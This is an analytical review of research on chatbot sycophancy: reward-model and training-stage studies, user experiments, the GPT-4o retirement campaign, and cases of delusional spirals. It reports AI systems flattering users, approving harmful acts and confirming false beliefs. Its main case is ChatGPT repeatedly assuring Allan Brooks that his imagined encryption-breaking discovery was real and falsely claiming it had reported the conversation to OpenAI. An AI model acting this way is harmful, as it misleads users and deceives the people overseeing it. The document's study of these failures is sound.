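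The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then had a model write many answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on these prompts and decreased on the others. Optimising for approval therefore made the model more honest on most prompts, which counts against the idea that people simply prefer flattery.

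Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with two answers, the developer would subtract 0.20 from the flattering answer's reward. But someone has to identify the flattering answers first, which can be hard when the agreement is implicit. The correction would also return the model only to its starting rate of 50%, and a model may be quite sycophantic before anyone votes on its answers.

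### Sycophancy before the vote

Two studies from late 2026 traced sycophancy through the stages of training, using open models whose developers had published intermediate versions. Both conclude that preference training is not the main source, or not the only one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models for sycophancy. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving advice, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

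| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
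| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the test of self-image, most of the rise happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate examples of good answers. There were also 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as there were preference data. Yang and colleagues found the pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers and measured how strongly different training texts produced it. The four sources that produced it most strongly all came from supervised fine-tuning. Their texts tended to be subjective, about named people, and full of words such as "glad" and "pleased".

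A model can therefore learn to flatter by imitation, without anyone rewarding it for flattery. But human approval may have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other, more powerful models wrote a sizable share of the examples, and those models had already gone through preference training. As expected, the winning answers in the preference data also showed more of the sycophantic pattern than the losing ones.

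In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. They gave 13 versions of models from five families multiple-choice questions, often with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Models that had only been pretrained already leaned towards the suggested answer, and leaned further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. The models presumably learned this from text in which people treat experts' claims as evidence. This is sensible up to a point, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

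The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. So giving in seems to come from training after pretraining, though not consistently from preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training. In the OLMo 2 family, they gave in more after each stage.

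This disagrees with the first three rows of the table, where pretrained models abandon correct answers most often. But the tests were quite different. Yang and colleagues used arguments that grew more elaborate and eventually cited sources, while Yao and colleagues used an objection with no argument. Pretrained models also produce more garbled replies, which makes them hard to judge in conversation.

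Yao and colleagues warn that such percentages depend on a model's confidence in its own answer as well as on the user's influence. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs its initial preference for its own. Suppose a model gives its own answer seven times the probability of the user's. A suggestion that makes the user's answer ten times more likely relative to the model's will make the model switch. If later training raises the model's initial preference to fifty to one, the same suggestion has just as much influence but no longer changes the answer. A low sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model has become more stubborn, possibly about its mistakes as well.

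These results concern small models, and neither study examined GPT-4o. They make it unlikely that users' votes fully explain why chatbots flatter people. But they don't undermine OpenAI's account of April 2025, which concerns a sudden increase in flattery from one version of a model to the next. Both versions had learned from much the same kind of text, so something OpenAI changed in the update must explain the increase. The thumbs signal is a plausible part of the explanation.

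### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers after an immediate backlash from users who wanted it back. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a report in Wired, dates its final removal from the app to 13 February 2026. A petition to keep the model drew more than 20,000 signatures. In China, where people have to get around a government block to use ChatGPT, some fans wrote to OpenAI's investors to complain.

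OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. One user replied, "We call it betrayal," in a post quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. Another said the model had renewed their will to live. The campaign to save the model continued after the shutdown. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that in October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the finished model for anyone to run, without the data or methods behind it, which he compared to asking for a dish without the recipe.

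At that point, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI planned to switch off the earliest version on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date the model will be removed from the interface.

These protests don't prove that people want to be deceived. The campaigners weren't asking for the April 2025 update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months before the protests began. They wanted a model that still had a reputation for sycophancy, and they gave several reasons for liking it. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when the model first went offline. More than 33% described it as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. Other users valued it as a creative partner or found its successors patronising. Someone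 can miss a warm conversational style without believing anything false, just as Ines can enjoy being told that her chatbot missed her.

The posts also come from people who cared enough to write them, so they don't show what most users of GPT-4o wanted, but they are evidence that some people will defend a flattering product after critics have publicly called it sycophantic. Experiments are better suited to testing whether such people recognise the flattery in their own conversations.

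### Whether the users deceived themselves together

Suppose Ines gives a thumbs-up to a ChatGPT answer that praises her business plan, and Paul does the same for one that praises his novel. OpenAI then trains the next version on their ratings and millions of others. Ines and Paul have each made the chatbot slightly more likely to flatter the other. If both end up overrating their own work, each has contributed to the other's mistake.

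This lacks most of what collective self-deception requires, though it looks like a form of it. Ines's click affects Paul whether or not she believes the praise, so it isn't joint self-deception. She might have clicked because the answer was well organised. The users haven't deceived themselves as a group either, since they have never agreed on a position or made a decision together. They vote separately, and probably few of them have any idea what their votes do.

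Many users may vote the same way without acting on a shared wish. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another won't reveal it, because they do agree. Their votes are then collective only in the sense that they are alike. The campaigners who organised to save GPT-4o acted together far more than the people who clicked the thumbs-up button, but they were trying to preserve a product, not a false belief.

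The users most closely resemble the shopkeepers in Kuran's model, who mislead one another without intending to. But no one adds up the shopkeepers' signs and decides what to do with the total, whereas a company decides whether to count users' clicks, how much weight to give them and how much they may change the model. OpenAI acknowledged that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

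OpenAI is a better candidate for self-deception than its users, because it had a commercial interest in a popular model and set aside its own testers' doubts. But most of the evidence it had before the launch was favourable, and the doubts were vague, so on Mele's account this may have been an ordinary mistake. In that case, the users who enjoyed the new version during the A/B test helped mislead the company, which took their enjoyment as a sign that the model was good.

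Unlike King Lear, who announced his contest, most users don't know they are judging one. A user comes closer to complicity if she knows she is judging, suspects that an answer flatters her, and rewards it anyway. Even then, a single click will hardly change the answers she gets, and nearly all of any effect it has will fall on other people.

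## Experiments on people who receive flattering answers from chatbots

When a user gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that called her business plan brilliant, we can't tell from the click what she liked about the answer. She may want to go on believing the plan is brilliant whether or not it is, she may have enjoyed the friendly tone, or she may have found the answer accurate and useful.

A person may like a chatbot's flattering answer because she enjoys the tone, thinks the answer is accurate, or wants to keep a belief regardless of whether it is true. Only the last motive could make her a willing partner in deception, and only if she also suspects that the chatbot is flattering her. If she enjoys the tone, kindly worded criticism might please her just as much. If she thinks the answer is accurate, she wanted the truth and did not get it, which may also be why some cancer patients gave high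 ratings to doctors who left them with false hope. Researchers can try to separate these motives by asking people what they think of a flattering chatbot and finding out whether they still want it once they know what it does.

### Advice about a quarrel

A set of experiments on the subject appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, and calculated the share that approved. They used three collections of text:

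- For 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers approved in 39% of cases. The models approved 48% more often.
- For 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the authors in 51% of cases.
- For 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of cases.

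Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that the models approved 49% more often than humans. They apparently mean percentage points, since 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, so it does not show that people never side with someone who behaved badly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

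The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat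 them as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right. Those who had received approval rated themselves 2.0 and 1.5 points higher in the two experiments with imagined disputes, and 1.0 point higher in the one with real quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

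Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments on imagined disputes with varied wording and on real quarrels, they also trusted the approving chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A warm, informal style did not make the approval more persuasive. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI system, but it influenced them no more.

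Nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, so the people who had them did not necessarily end up with a false belief. But the researchers assigned them to the two chatbots at random, so their quarrels were probably similar on average, and the difference in their ratings came from the chatbots. Each chatbot received its instructions before the story, so its approval was no better evidence than the praise of a student who would have said the same about a bad book.

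The disapproving chatbot's verdict was as worthless as the approving one's, which makes the results harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies for approval. Some of the one-point difference may come from people whom the disapproving chatbot talked into feeling guilty. People may also have preferred the approving chatbot partly because they disliked one that condemned them whatever they told it.

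### Whether users noticed the bias

Many participants did not seem to think the approving chatbot was biased, and they frequently called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had approved or disapproved of them. In the experiment that measured how objective the adviser seemed, approval had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective.

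This suggests that many of them wanted an accurate answer and thought they had one. It isn't conclusive, because people may call a reply objective because it convinced them. People who want to deceive themselves also have a motive for seeing a flattering chatbot as impartial, since praise from an obviously biased source would do little to support their belief. But someone who sincerely considers a chatbot objective isn't knowingly helping it deceive her.

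*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices worked on technical problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. It reports that users largely failed to notice the effect of sycophancy. In interviews, many said they had noticed a difference between the chatbots but attributed it to how they had worded their questions. One believed they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions.

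People recognise sycophancy much more easily when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. The two results are compatible if Levine is right that people do not normally consider whether a speaker is honest until something prompts them to. A user may be able to recognise a chatbot's flattery but not think to look for it.

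### Approval and accuracy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version was told to look for reasons why the user might be right and to disagree only gently. The hard-sycophantic version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline version had no special instructions.

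Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human participants. All four answered between 53 and 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. Their accuracy differed greatly on another set of questions, where the user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants could send up to seven messages on each proposal, and afterwards they rated the assistant on five-point scales. The table shows how the ratings of the other versions differed from those of the objective version, adjusted for other differences between participants.

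| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that best held on to correct answers was therefore the one people liked least. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline version. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. The emails improved slightly with every version, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in the emails' final quality, which another language model graded.

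Naveed and Fain acknowledge that these results can't directly show whether users would prefer less accurate answers, because the accuracy test used questions that participants never saw and the policy proposals have no agreed right answer. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed its disagreement.

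People did not rate the hard-sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline version, which is some evidence against a general desire for flattery. If they wanted agreement for its own sake, they should have rated the hard-sycophantic version highest. One reason for the lack of a clear difference may be that the baseline version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on three tests. The study could also have missed a small difference, since only about fifty people used each version.

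*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares three chatbots given the same instructions about tone and style. One agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that users tend to prefer sycophantic AI systems to ones that push back. If the chatbots did sound alike, tone is unlikely to explain that preference.

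People may prefer agreement because they want to feel understood, not because they want to believe something false. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot makes people feel understood by telling them they were right, they often believe it.

The ratings that developers use to train chatbots also give limited support to the idea that people reward falsehoods. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of these ratings, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This pattern is what we would expect if people reward agreement because they think it is correct.

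### Users' own accounts

Researchers chose the chatbots that participants used in these experiments. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, instead studied what people say about the chatbots they use in their own lives. They searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They read posts and comments closely to identify themes, then estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it.

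Many of these users had detected sycophancy without help from researchers. Some noticed stock phrases of praise at the start of every answer. Others tested for it. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a new business, deliberately proposed ideas with obvious flaws, and ChatGPT supported them all. Users also put the same question to several chatbots, or reworded a question and asked it again to see whether the answer changed to suit them.

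Users who disliked the flattery often did something about it. About 8% of the discussions were about instructions for making ChatGPT more critical, and some users switched to another chatbot. One user had learned to skip the compliments. ChatGPT had convinced another that a project would succeed, but that user felt foolish on learning how readily it praised people, and gave the project up. Someone who wanted to be deceived would be very unlikely to react that way.

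About 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, slightly more than the 9.5% that expressed serious concern. These estimates are rough because counting words doesn't reliably detect irony or show what a compliment refers to. Some people who valued the behaviour were isolated, had low self-esteem or were coping with trauma. Some said ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One defended it by citing "unconditional positive regard", a principle of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. ELIZA imitated the way Rogers's followers talked.

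Not all of this is flattery in the relevant sense. Telling someone in distress that it took courage to ask for help may be both comforting and true. A person who values such remarks isn't asking for a false belief, though she might find it hard to tell when the chatbot then says something false.

A few users blamed themselves or other users for the flattery. One argued that a chatbot reflects what people type, so anyone who gives it muddled or contradictory ideas will turn it into a yes-man. Another thought that all users shape ChatGPT's behaviour together, and admitted to liking a lot of affirmation, which other people would have to put up with. This user at least suspected that the answers were flattering and was content to encourage them. A third described how lonely people come to accept a chatbot's sycophancy, and was trying to stop "letting myself be deceived", in the researchers' paraphrase.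 This account comes closest to complicity, because it describes someone who saw through the flattery and went along with it for a time.

We can't tell how common such people are, because the discussions of sycophancy include only users who have noticed it. These users are likely to be more aware of it than most.

### Telling users about the flattery

The best evidence that people want to be deceived would be that they still prefer a flattering chatbot after learning that it flatters them. If they like it only because they think it is accurate, they should lose interest when they learn that it isn't. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) similarly predict in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people who examine a chatbot's praise carefully, and notice that it conflicts with their own experience or with other sources, will distrust it.

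*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an earlier experiment, supports them. Its participants worked with a model that agreed with whatever they believed. Even those who had no access to the correct answers came to distrust it, because it agreed with them when they expected it to correct them. Only two people in that group said anything positive about it, one of whom said "it was nice to make me believe in my answer". But most people have little reason to care whether their answers in an experiment are right, and care much more about whether they behaved badly towards a friend.

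Ibrahim and colleagues tested disclosure with that kind of question. They had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with the same flattering chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had used. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three labels above the conversation the whole time:

- The basic label stated only that the chatbot was an AI system and not human.
- The sycophancy label added that it might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong.
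- The impact label also stated that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels led people to trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between about a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. The labels did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. People who saw a label felt as understood and cared for as those who saw none.

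Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. Their results do not rule out that the stronger labels reduced people's conviction by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, so the labels offer slight protection at best.

The participants' wish to return fell a little when they saw the stronger labels. One would expect the opposite from people looking for flattery, so this does not suggest that they wanted to be deceived. The chatbot's influence mostly survived the warning, but flattery can influence people against their will. The students who received a shop's blatantly flattering leaflet also kept some of their good impression of the shop after discounting the praise.

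The labels were also easy to disregard. They warned that the chatbot *might* agree with users who were wrong, and a user who thinks she was right can accept this without applying it to herself. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that people often admit a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. An effective disclosure would have to be about the user's own conversation.

Cheng and colleagues told participants whether their chatbot had instructions to agree or disagree, but only after collecting all the ratings. A stronger test could ask for the ratings again after that disclosure. Researchers could also show participants what the same chatbot says to the other person in their quarrel. Naveed and Fain gave their assistants 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. The hard-sycophantic version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of them, and even the baseline version did so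 in 25%.

Participants who had seen such a pair of verdicts could then choose the same flattering chatbot, a warm but frank one, or a blunt one for their next quarrel. Those who had wanted accuracy would presumably drop the flattering chatbot, and those who had enjoyed its tone could switch to the warm, frank one. Someone who kept the flattering chatbot might still want it only for comfort. But if she also relied on its verdict in deciding not to apologise, she would be willingly taking part in her own deception.

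Such a test would have to last longer than the existing ones. Paid participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes and then reported what they intended to do. Nobody checked whether they later apologised. People who have consulted a chatbot for months, and perhaps ended a friendship on its advice, would have much more to lose by admitting that it had flattered them.

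## Delusions that grow in long chatbot conversations

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Canada, talked to ChatGPT for more than 300 hours in three weeks. He became convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery that threatened the world's computer security.

Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the people affected typically have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that often accompany psychosis, so some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions".

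### Three weeks in May

The New York Times reported the case in August 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied the full conversation of more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes his findings. Brooks is also suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes many of the messages, though his lawyers chose them to support his claims.

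According to the complaint, Brooks had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like emails and recipes. The trouble began when he asked it to explain pi. When he remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". The conversation led to a theory that numbers can "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics".

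The theory became frightening when ChatGPT claimed the theory could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. On 13 May, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It answered that it was not, and that he had already cracked encryption keys. With its help, he wrote to warn the National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies. When they did not reply, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

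Brooks asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was. When he asked if he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." On 19 May, he mentioned that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother had not seen the work and that Brooks was making a discovery.

He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. After consulting Gemini further and trying other chatbots, he stopped believing in it. He then confronted ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory but later conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". It also claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Adler found this so convincing that he asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not make such reports.

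Adler also ran OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label messages by type, on one of Brooks's conversations. They marked 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages as over-validating and 86% as showing unwavering agreement. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But OpenAI had withdrawn its notoriously sycophantic update by the end of April, so that update can't explain what happened to Brooks in May.

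### Whether Brooks deceived himself

Brooks had reasons to want the theory to be true. He told a friend that he could patent it and become wealthy. He kept going despite his brother's doubts and the agencies' silence, much as the self-deceivers in Mele's examples discount contrary evidence or count it as support.

However, ChatGPT supplied these interpretations. It attributed the agencies' silence to the seriousness of the discovery, and it explained to Brooks why his brother's opinion should not count. Plutarch's flatterer, by contrast, drove away his patron's true friends.

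It is also hard to call Brooks complicit, because he pursued his suspicion repeatedly. His mistake was to keep asking ChatGPT, when its reliability was what he doubted. Some of his questions may have been requests for reassurance, and we can't tell from the transcript how much he hoped for a particular answer. But he eventually looked elsewhere and accepted what he found.

### A delusion for two

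Psychiatrists have long described *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. In the classic version, someone with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to a close companion without one. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, compare this to what can happen between a user and a chatbot. The user voices an odd belief and the chatbot affirms it. The user becomes more confident and says so, which leads the chatbot to affirm the belief more strongly. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) summarises their account as a "single-person echo chamber".

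*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison with *folie à deux* casts the chatbot as the psychotic partner, although a chatbot isn't insane. It adds that the latest diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate condition. The first objection applies more to the classic version of the comparison than to the feedback loop. Dohnány and colleagues say only that the loop resembles *folie à deux* in extreme cases, and they use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play the role of someone with beliefs.

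If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can't take part in joint self-deception the way two friends discussing a diagnosis can. To do so, ChatGPT would need to believe in chronoarithmics and have something like a wish that distorted how it handled the evidence. Its training for approval has a similar effect to such a wish, but it can tend to produce agreeable sentences without believing them.

The complaint cites ChatGPT's confession as an indication that both ChatGPT and OpenAI knew what Brooks was going through. A simpler explanation is that Brooks had changed his mind and ChatGPT, after some resistance, agreed with him again. It is also doubtful that ChatGPT lied about reporting the conversation, as Nolan and the complaint both say, because lying requires believing that what one says is false.

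A chatbot can help produce a delusion without sharing it. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and the things she uses. Someone who relies on a notebook to remember her appointments, for instance, does part of her remembering with the notebook. Osler argues that people who rely on chatbots to think, remember and tell their own story can likewise "hallucinate *with* AI", rather than only receive its errors.

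In Osler's account, a chatbot can introduce a mistake, or it can affirm and elaborate a delusion that the user brings to it. Her example of the second is Jaswant Singh Chail, who discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a Replika chatbot before breaking into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. Osler thinks chatbots are unusually seductive because they work both as tools and as something like another person. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can express approval of the user's mistakes.

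Brooks's case involved both. He brought a vague dissatisfaction with mathematics, and ChatGPT contributed the name, the claim about encryption and the reasons for ignoring doubters. Osler's account describes this well, but it leaves open whether Brooks's contribution was self-deception, since someone can help build a false belief by reasoning honestly from bad material.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm and found that both the users and the chatbots played a part. They used a language model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their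 messages. But Moore and colleagues kept only conversations that contained delusions, with no ordinary ones for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures whether sycophancy made delusions more likely.

### How a rational user can be misled

A user may spiral into a false belief without wanting to believe it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a model of a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly.

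Suppose that a vaccine is safe, and that the user initially thinks it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. She knows that if it is safe, 60% of reports about it will be reassuring and 40% alarming, and that if it is dangerous, the percentages will be the other way round. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident that the vaccine is dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
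2. The chatbot looks up two reports, which the user does not see.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. If it is impartial, it picks one at random and describes it truthfully. If it is sycophantic, it gives whichever answer best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one.
4. The user revises her opinion, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reassuring report multiplies the odds that the vaccine is safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each alarming one divides them by 1.5. So she will be 99% confident that the vaccine is dangerous once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is less than 1%.

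Now suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but can't invent anything. If the user says the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot gives her an alarming report whenever at least one of the two reports is alarming, which is 64% of the time. If she says it is safe, she gets an alarming report only when both are alarming, which is 16% of the time. At first she is equally likely to say either, so she gets an alarming report 40% of the time on average, the same as with an impartial chatbot.

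But if she happens to hear three more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she becomes 77% confident that the vaccine is dangerous. She then says so more often, and the share of alarming reports rises to 53%. While she remains this confident, the chatbot's choices tend to push her further from the truth. With these numbers, she has about a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% confident in the falsehood, even though every report she hears is true.

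Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from never to always. They counted how often users became 99% confident in the falsehood and compared this with the rate for an impartial chatbot. They also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often it is.

| Chatbot | User who assumes it is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
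|---|---|---|
| May invent reports | Misled more often even if 10% of replies are sycophantic; half of users misled if all are | Misled more often if 10 to 50% of replies are sycophantic; the rate falls from 60% |
| Gives only true reports | Misled less often than by invented reports, but still more than by an impartial chatbot | Misled more often if at least 20% of replies are sycophantic |

A user who knows about sycophancy soon notices a chatbot that nearly always agrees with her, and discounts what it tells her. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect, especially if everything the chatbot reports is true. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. When users assumed the chatbot was impartial, this one misled them less often than the sycophantic one did, so the harm comes from agreement as well as from false information.

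### What the model shows about self-deception

The user in the model has no hopes or fears, and she doesn't treat any report more favourably than another. She therefore doesn't meet Mele's condition for self-deception that a motive must bias how the person handles evidence. If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, the reports she has heard also appear to support the false belief, so she isn't believing against her evidence. She comes to her false belief much as a car buyer does when he trusts a dishonest seller. Someone can therefore become wildly wrong during a long conversation with a chatbot without having deceived herself.

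The model's largest effects depend on the user's mistake about the chatbot. If she correctly estimates how often chatbots are sycophantic, then averaged over the chatbots she might meet, her chance of becoming 99% confident in something false is at most about 1%, because people whose confidence is well founded are wrong at most once in a hundred times at that level. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that warning users can make the effect small, but point out that even a tiny increase matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

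This limits how well the model explains Brooks. Chandra and colleagues note that he came to suspect sycophancy but continued to spiral, and they suggest that the informed user helps explain this. It seems more likely that he discounted ChatGPT's answers far less than an ideal reasoner would have. He may have trusted it because it had been useful for two years, which needn't involve self-deception. He may also have trusted it because it praised him, in which case his wishes played a part.

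The model leaves out other things that matter in real cases. Its user hears about the vaccine only from the chatbot, while Brooks had a brother who disagreed. The user would also change her mind given enough contrary evidence. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite such evidence, so the model explains false confidence rather than clinical delusion. By that standard, Brooks's belief may not have been a typical delusion either, since he gave it up after consulting other chatbots.

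### How common such cases are

Nobody knows how many people have developed delusions because of a chatbot. The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 560,000 people a week. But *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that the figure does not separate delusions associated with AI from other psychosis. Any product with so many users will have some who are psychotic or manic for unrelated reasons.

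The estimate has other weaknesses. It rests on automated analysis and has not been peer reviewed, according to the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

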